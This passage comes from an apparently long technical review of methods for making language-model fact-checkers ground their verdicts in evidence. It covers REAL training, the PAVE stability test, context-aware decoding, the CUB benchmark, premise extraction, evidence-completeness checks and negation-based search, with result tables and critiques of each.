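| Climate-FEVER | 69.35 | 84.45 | 84.79 | 74.86 | 37.14 | 3.92 | 95.58 |
| Check-COVID | 83.05 | 87.91 | 91.08 | 88.90 | 44.72 | 9.24 | 92.64 |

After one deletion on FEVER, the REAL version kept the original label on about 1% of claims, compared with 86% for the ordinarily trained version. The method also raised Qwen-2.5-7B's IS on FEVER from 59.95% to 99.04%.

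Deng and colleagues write that this doesn't reduce accuracy. That is true relative to the untrained models in their main comparison, but a model with any training on FEVER labels would probably beat those. The fairest comparison is with the version that had the same extra sentences and no deletions, and REAL is less accurate than that version on all four test sets. Three of the gaps are about two points or less and could be noise, since the researchers used a single random seed. The ten-point gap on Climate-FEVER is much less likely to be noise. REAL also scores lower than ordinary training on that test set, with 74.86% compared to 84.45%.

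Annotators judged the evidence decisive for every claim in these tests, so an abstention always counts as an error. Half of REAL's training examples teach the model to abstain, which may have made it too cautious. Climate-FEVER would expose this caution because its evidence consists of isolated sentences from different sources, which can look incomplete. But the ordinary version probably got some of its additional correct verdicts from memory, since it kept nearly all its verdicts after the cited sentences were removed. Losing those correct verdicts is acceptable under the grounding standard if the evidence was weak.

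The extra sentences had a different effect from the deletions. Without them, IS was almost the same, but on SciFact the model cited only 42% of the gold sentences instead of 73%. Label accuracy on Climate-FEVER was slightly higher without them (77.40%).

The high IS scores should also be discounted somewhat, because REAL trains the model on nearly the same task as the test. Training deletes the gold sentences, and the test deletes the sentences the model cited. In both cases, the model sees a document on the right subject with the important part missing and has to abstain. The results on SciFact and Check-COVID show that the model learned more than a quirk of Wikipedia articles, but those tests also rely on deleting sentences.

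A bigger gap is that neither the training nor the test changes what the evidence states. A verifier could get almost perfect deletion scores by abstaining when it finds no sentence on the point at issue and otherwise answering from memory. Given the Sydney sentence, it would still return "supported". Pairs like VitaminC's, in which a small edit to the evidence reverses the correct verdict, would reveal this problem.

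### Choosing between memory and evidence

False evidence easily misleads a verifier that follows its evidence closely. Sun and colleagues, who designed the PAVE test (Prior-Aware Verifier Evaluation), propose a method that decides for each claim whether to use the evidence. The method discards the evidence if adding it makes the model's answers vary much more from run to run.

1. Give the model the claim alone five times, and record the probability that it gives to "True" each time.
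2. Do the same with the claim and the evidence together.
3. Calculate how much the probabilities vary within each set of five, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD).
4. Subtract the second result from the first: Δ = JSD(memory) − JSD(evidence).
5. If Δ is at or below a threshold, return the verdict from memory. Otherwise, return the verdict based on the evidence.

The researchers set the threshold on separate claims, and it was between −0.08 and −0.06. Because the threshold is negative, the method uses the evidence unless it makes the answers clearly less stable.

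For *K* runs with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₖ and a mean of *p̄*, the divergence is

JSD = *H*(*p̄*) − (1/*K*) × [*H*(*p*₁) + … + *H*(*p*ₖ)]

where *H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). *H* is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 when *p* is 0.5 and 0 when *p* is 0 or 1. If every run gives the same probability, the JSD is zero.

In an invented example with two runs instead of five, the model gives the Queen claim a probability of 0.98 both times without evidence, so JSD(memory) is 0. With the Sydney sentence, it gives 0.8 and then 0.2. Their mean, 0.5, has an entropy of 1, and each run has an entropy of 0.72, so JSD(evidence) is 1 − 0.72 = 0.28. Δ is −0.28, well below the threshold, so the method keeps the remembered verdict, "supported".

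Now suppose the Sydney sentence convinces the model completely, and the model gives the claim a probability of 0.05 both times. Both divergences are zero, so Δ is zero and the method returns "refuted". The method can catch false evidence only if that evidence leaves the model uncertain, so the carefully revised falsehoods in the last section would probably go undetected. It can also discard accurate evidence if that evidence makes a confidently mistaken model less certain.

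In one of Sun and colleagues' cases, whether their method rejected misleading evidence depended on how stability was measured. The claim was about students arrested at school. Given the misleading evidence, the model returned "refute" all ten times, but the recorded probabilities ranged from 0.40 to 0.94. The divergence was 0.2239, compared with 0.0011 for the claim alone, so the method correctly kept the verdict the model gave from memory. For models that don't reveal their probabilities, the researchers count verdicts instead. By that count, both sets of answers were perfectly consistent, so the method would have accepted the misleading evidence.

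The table gives the method's accuracy in per cent. "Overall" is the average of its accuracy with false evidence and with accurate evidence. The best alternative is the most accurate of the other methods the researchers ran on that model. The first column comes from their main experiment, which may have used different claims.

| Model | Memory alone | False evidence | Accurate evidence | Overall | Best alternative, overall |
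|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 87.72 | 56.80 | 69.12 | 62.97 | 61.47 |
| Llama3-8B | 61.25 | 59.00 | 65.20 | 62.10 | 58.05 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.51 | 55.38 | 67.14 | 61.26 | 61.12 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 60.00 | 51.12 | 65.01 | 58.07 | 62.22 |
| Phi-4 | 42.33 | 52.40 | 63.60 | 58.00 | 59.55 |
| Mistral-7B | 14.74 | 51.20 | 62.96 | 57.08 | 50.50 |

The task has two labels, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. A verifier that always followed the evidence would also average 50%, since it would be right whenever the evidence was accurate and wrong whenever it was false. With the method, Llama3-8B reaches 62.10%, which is only about 12 points better than either.

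Answering from memory alone is a harder baseline to beat. If the claims are comparable, Llama3-8B would have done about as well by ignoring the evidence, and Qwen3-32B about 25 points better. Phi-4 and Mistral-7B improved a lot, but they started below chance.

Half of the evidence in this test is false, which is probably a larger share than an ordinary search would return. But none of the models reached 70% even with accurate evidence, so a mix with less false evidence wouldn't raise the scores much.

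The stability method also takes ten model calls per claim. For four of the six models, the best alternative was to use the evidence only if the model first judged it correct. With GPT-4o-mini, this alternative came within 0.14 points of the stability method.

### Changing how the model picks its words

A developer can also intervene while the model is writing. *Context-aware decoding* calculates the next token's probabilities with and without the passage, and boosts the tokens that the passage made more likely. Suppose the Sydney sentence lowers the probability of "London" from 90% to 50% and raises that of "Sydney" from 1% to 40%. Picking the most likely token would still produce "London". Context-aware decoding would favour "Sydney", because the passage made it forty times more likely. The answer would then follow the passage, as the grounding standard requires, but it would be false.

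*CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared seven techniques for controlling how models use passages, on up to 11 models. Two are related to context-aware decoding. COIECD tries to detect when the passage conflicts with the model's memory and to intervene only then. ACD blends the model's probabilities with and without the passage according to how uncertain each set is, which is meant to limit the damage from irrelevant passages. The other five are fine-tuning, better prompts, a "multi-agent" procedure in which the model separately checks the passage's relevance and its own answer's faithfulness, and two versions of Jin and colleagues' method of suppressing attention heads.

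The benchmark uses three kinds of passage. Gold passages contain the right answer, conflicting passages support a different one, and irrelevant passages don't help. For gold and conflicting passages, a model scores a point if it gives the passage's answer. For irrelevant passages, it scores a point if it repeats the answer it gave without a passage. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-32B, in per cent, on Natural Questions and on DRUID, the set of real claims and search results described earlier. The table omits DRUID's irrelevant passages because there are only about 17.

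| Technique | Questions, gold | Questions, conflicting | Questions, irrelevant | DRUID, gold | DRUID, conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3 | 66.7 | 39.7 | 98.2 | 19.8 |
| Better prompt | 77.2 | 66.9 | 42.8 | 98.2 | 22.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 79.2 | 69.2 | 46.3 | 98.0 | 9.7 |
| COIECD | 76.1 | 67.4 | 32.7 | 97.1 | 27.8 |
| ACD | 75.7 | 56.1 | 57.6 | 97.6 | 14.1 |

ACD made the model much better at ignoring irrelevant passages but much worse at following conflicting ones. COIECD did the reverse, though its gain on conflicting passages was tiny. Hagström and colleagues found this trade-off across the benchmark and conclude that no existing technique handles both relevant and irrelevant passages well. A technique that makes a model rely more on passages will usually make it rely more on irrelevant ones too, unless the technique can tell which are relevant.

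Fine-tuning is a partial exception, because it improved all three scores on Natural Questions but halved the score on DRUID's conflicting passages. Many of those passages don't settle the claim, so the right response is to abstain. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-32B was better at this than the base version in the table, scoring 43.2% without any technique.

The scores reward grounding, even when it produces a false answer. For the conflicting questions, the researchers replaced the correct answer in the passage with a wrong one. ACD lowered the rate at which Qwen2.5-32B repeated the wrong answer from 66.7% to 56.1%. This drop counts against ACD, but the share of correct answers to the same questions rose from 20.8% to 31.4%, so ACD did better by the truth standard.

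The "irrelevant" label is sometimes wrong too. For 14% of the passages labelled irrelevant on Natural Questions, at least five of nine models switched to the correct answer after reading the passage. Some of those passages probably contained the answer, and the benchmark penalised models for using it.

A technique can look far better on artificial facts than it is. On CounterFact, which uses single sentences about simple facts, a better prompt raised GPT-4.1's score on conflicting passages from 25.7% to 95.6%. The standard CounterFact prompt had contained no instructions, so it was easy to improve. On Natural Questions, prompting lowered the score from 54.2% to 49.2%. Techniques tested only on sentences like "The capital of France is Rome" therefore warrant caution.

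The multi-agent procedure raised GPT-4.1's score on irrelevant questions from 52.2% to 76.0%, but lowered its score on conflicting ones from 54.2% to 45.7%. The researchers examined the relevance checks and found that models sometimes called a passage irrelevant because it contradicted what they knew, which would lead a fact-checker to discard evidence that could correct it. This happened mostly on CounterFact, even though the models were instructed to ignore their own knowledge.

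### Extracting the premises first

Another approach leaves the model alone and adds steps around it. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Premise-Grounded Answer Validation and Editing for Retrieval-Augmented LLMs*, divide the work into four steps:

1. The model turns the retrieved text into a list of short statements that bear on the question.
2. It drafts an answer and a brief rationale from that list.
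3. A separate prompt scores how well the list supports the draft, from 0 to 1.
4. If the score is below a fixed threshold, the model revises the draft.

The test used GPT-4o mini and 1,000 questions from each of two datasets. PubMedQA has biomedical questions answered yes, no or maybe, and SQuAD has questions whose answers are short phrases in a passage. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Method | PubMedQA | SQuAD |
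|---|---|---|
| Answer directly from the passages | 71.2 | 62.4 |
| Score the draft, without extracting statements | 71.9 | 63.6 |
| All four steps | 73.3 | 95.1 |

The gain on SQuAD is very large, but the form of the answers may explain a good part of it. In the 100 SQuAD questions that the researchers examined in detail, the median answer was 71 tokens with scoring alone and two tokens with all four steps. The median correct answer was also two tokens. The grading gave credit for answers equivalent to the right phrase, so a long explanation that contained the phrase may have counted as wrong. Telling the basic system to answer in a few words would show how much of the gain remains.

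PubMedQA is closer to claim checking, since its "maybe" answer is similar to "not enough information". The full method answered 21 more of its 1,000 questions correctly than the basic system did, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The design can also miss omissions in the extracted list, because the later steps of drafting, scoring and revision all use that list instead of the original text. If the model leaves out a condition, such as the rule that only Japanese women could join a trial, a claim that ignores the condition can still get a high support score. ClaimCheck's summaries could omit conditions in the same way. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they assessed the quality of the extraction only through its effect on the answers. A second check against the original passages would catch some omissions but would require another model call.

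When a verdict is wrong, the list still lets a human reader see whether the model missed a fact or drew the wrong conclusion from it, which a single-step verdict doesn't reveal.

### Checking whether the evidence is complete

Cheng and colleagues tried two remedies for language models' tendency to accept claims on incomplete evidence. The first was a longer GPT-4o prompt with a checklist for whether the evidence was relevant, complete and free of repetition. The second used the entailment classifiers described earlier.

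The table shows the percentage of claims each verifier judged correctly when the evidence was complete and when some was missing. HotpotQA and MuSiQue are sets of questions that require several passages to answer, and the researchers turned these questions into claims.

| Dataset | GPT-4o, complete | GPT-4o, incomplete | With checklist, complete | With checklist, incomplete | Classifier, complete | Classifier, incomplete |
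|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 97.4 | 34.4 | 88.2 | 62.9 | 87.1 | 79.4 |
| WiCE | 68.4 | 85.3 | 49.8 | 96.8 | 54.7 | 96.1 |
| HotpotQA | 82.2 | 74.8 | 79.4 | 87.4 | 82.2 | 90.2 |
| MuSiQue | 48.0 | 84.2 | 44.6 | 90.8 | 47.6 | 94.8 |

The checklist made GPT-4o more cautious on every dataset. This helped on EntailmentBank and HotpotQA, where it caught many more incomplete sets of evidence than it wrongly rejected complete ones, but on WiCE the wrong rejections outweighed the benefit. Prompts aimed at narrower problems, such as those that repeat the question after each page or tell the model to check a source's statistics, had mixed results in the tests described earlier.

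On HotpotQA and MuSiQue, the classifier distinguished complete from incomplete evidence better than GPT-4o did. It accepted about as many complete sets and rejected more of the incomplete ones, so its predictions should be useful. Cheng and colleagues added them to the language models' prompts, presented as the predictions of an outside model. On average, the language models then caught more incomplete and uninformative evidence but accepted less of the evidence that was sufficient. Pavlíček and colleagues found the same drawback with their checking rules.

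Cheng and colleagues report these results as changes from the language model's own performance, so the results don't show whether combining the model with the classifier works better than the classifier alone. A developer who only needs to know whether the evidence is complete might do better to use the classifier's answer directly and have the language model explain it. But the test covers only whether the evidence establishes a claim, so it doesn't show how well either system would separate "refuted" from "not enough information".

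### Searching for the opposite claim

All the methods so far work with whatever passages the search returned, but *Contradiction to Consensus* (Biswas and Uzuner, 2026) changes the search itself. A language model writes a negation of the claim, and the system searches Wikipedia, PubMed and Google for both versions. It then gives the verifier the sentences most similar to the claim. This serves the truth standard, since it tries to supply better evidence rather than make the verifier follow the evidence more closely. The idea is sensible because a single opposing document can make models less easily swayed by repetition.

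They tested five models on four datasets. Excluding one published result that appears to be a copying error, adding the negation raised accuracy in 44 of 59 combinations of model, dataset and source. With Google as the source, accuracy rose in 18 of 20 combinations, and the average gain across all 20 was 1.7 percentage points. The researchers describe typical gains of 2% to 10%, but these are relative. Their largest example, a 10.4% gain for Llama 3.3 70B on SciFact, is a rise from 55.0% to 60.7%.

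Opposing evidence may not have caused the gains, because some of the negations don't oppose the claim. One claim was that a lack of vitamin B12 increases homocysteine, and its negation was that a surplus of B12 decreases it. Both could be true. Another claim was that low birth weight causes 5% of perinatal deaths, and its negation, that 95% have some other cause, restates the claim. The second search may have helped only because it used different wording. Searching with a paraphrase of the claim instead, and keeping the same number of sentences, would test this.

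The system may even discard useful evidence when it combines the two searches. The published formula keeps only sentences that appeared in exactly one search. Searches for "Queen formed in London" and "Queen did not form in London" would both be likely to return sentence 1, which settles the claim, so software that follows the formula exactly would discard that sentence. The description in words is less clear, and the software may just remove the second copy.

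More sources didn't always help. On LIAR, a set of political claims with six labels, all five models did worse with the combined evidence than with evidence from Google alone. Llama 3.1 405B fell from 41.5% to 32.0%. PubMed contains little about most political claims, and its sentences may have displaced useful ones or distracted the models from them.

On AVeriTeC, the best result with combined evidence was 57.4%, also from Llama 3.1 405B. This is below the 61% that always answering "refuted" would score on the development set. The searches had no date limit, so Google could also return the fact-check that supplied the label.

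Biswas and Uzuner also report the model's confidence separately for each source, so a reader can see when results from Google and Wikipedia support different verdicts, which a single label hides. The model was more confident when the sources agreed.
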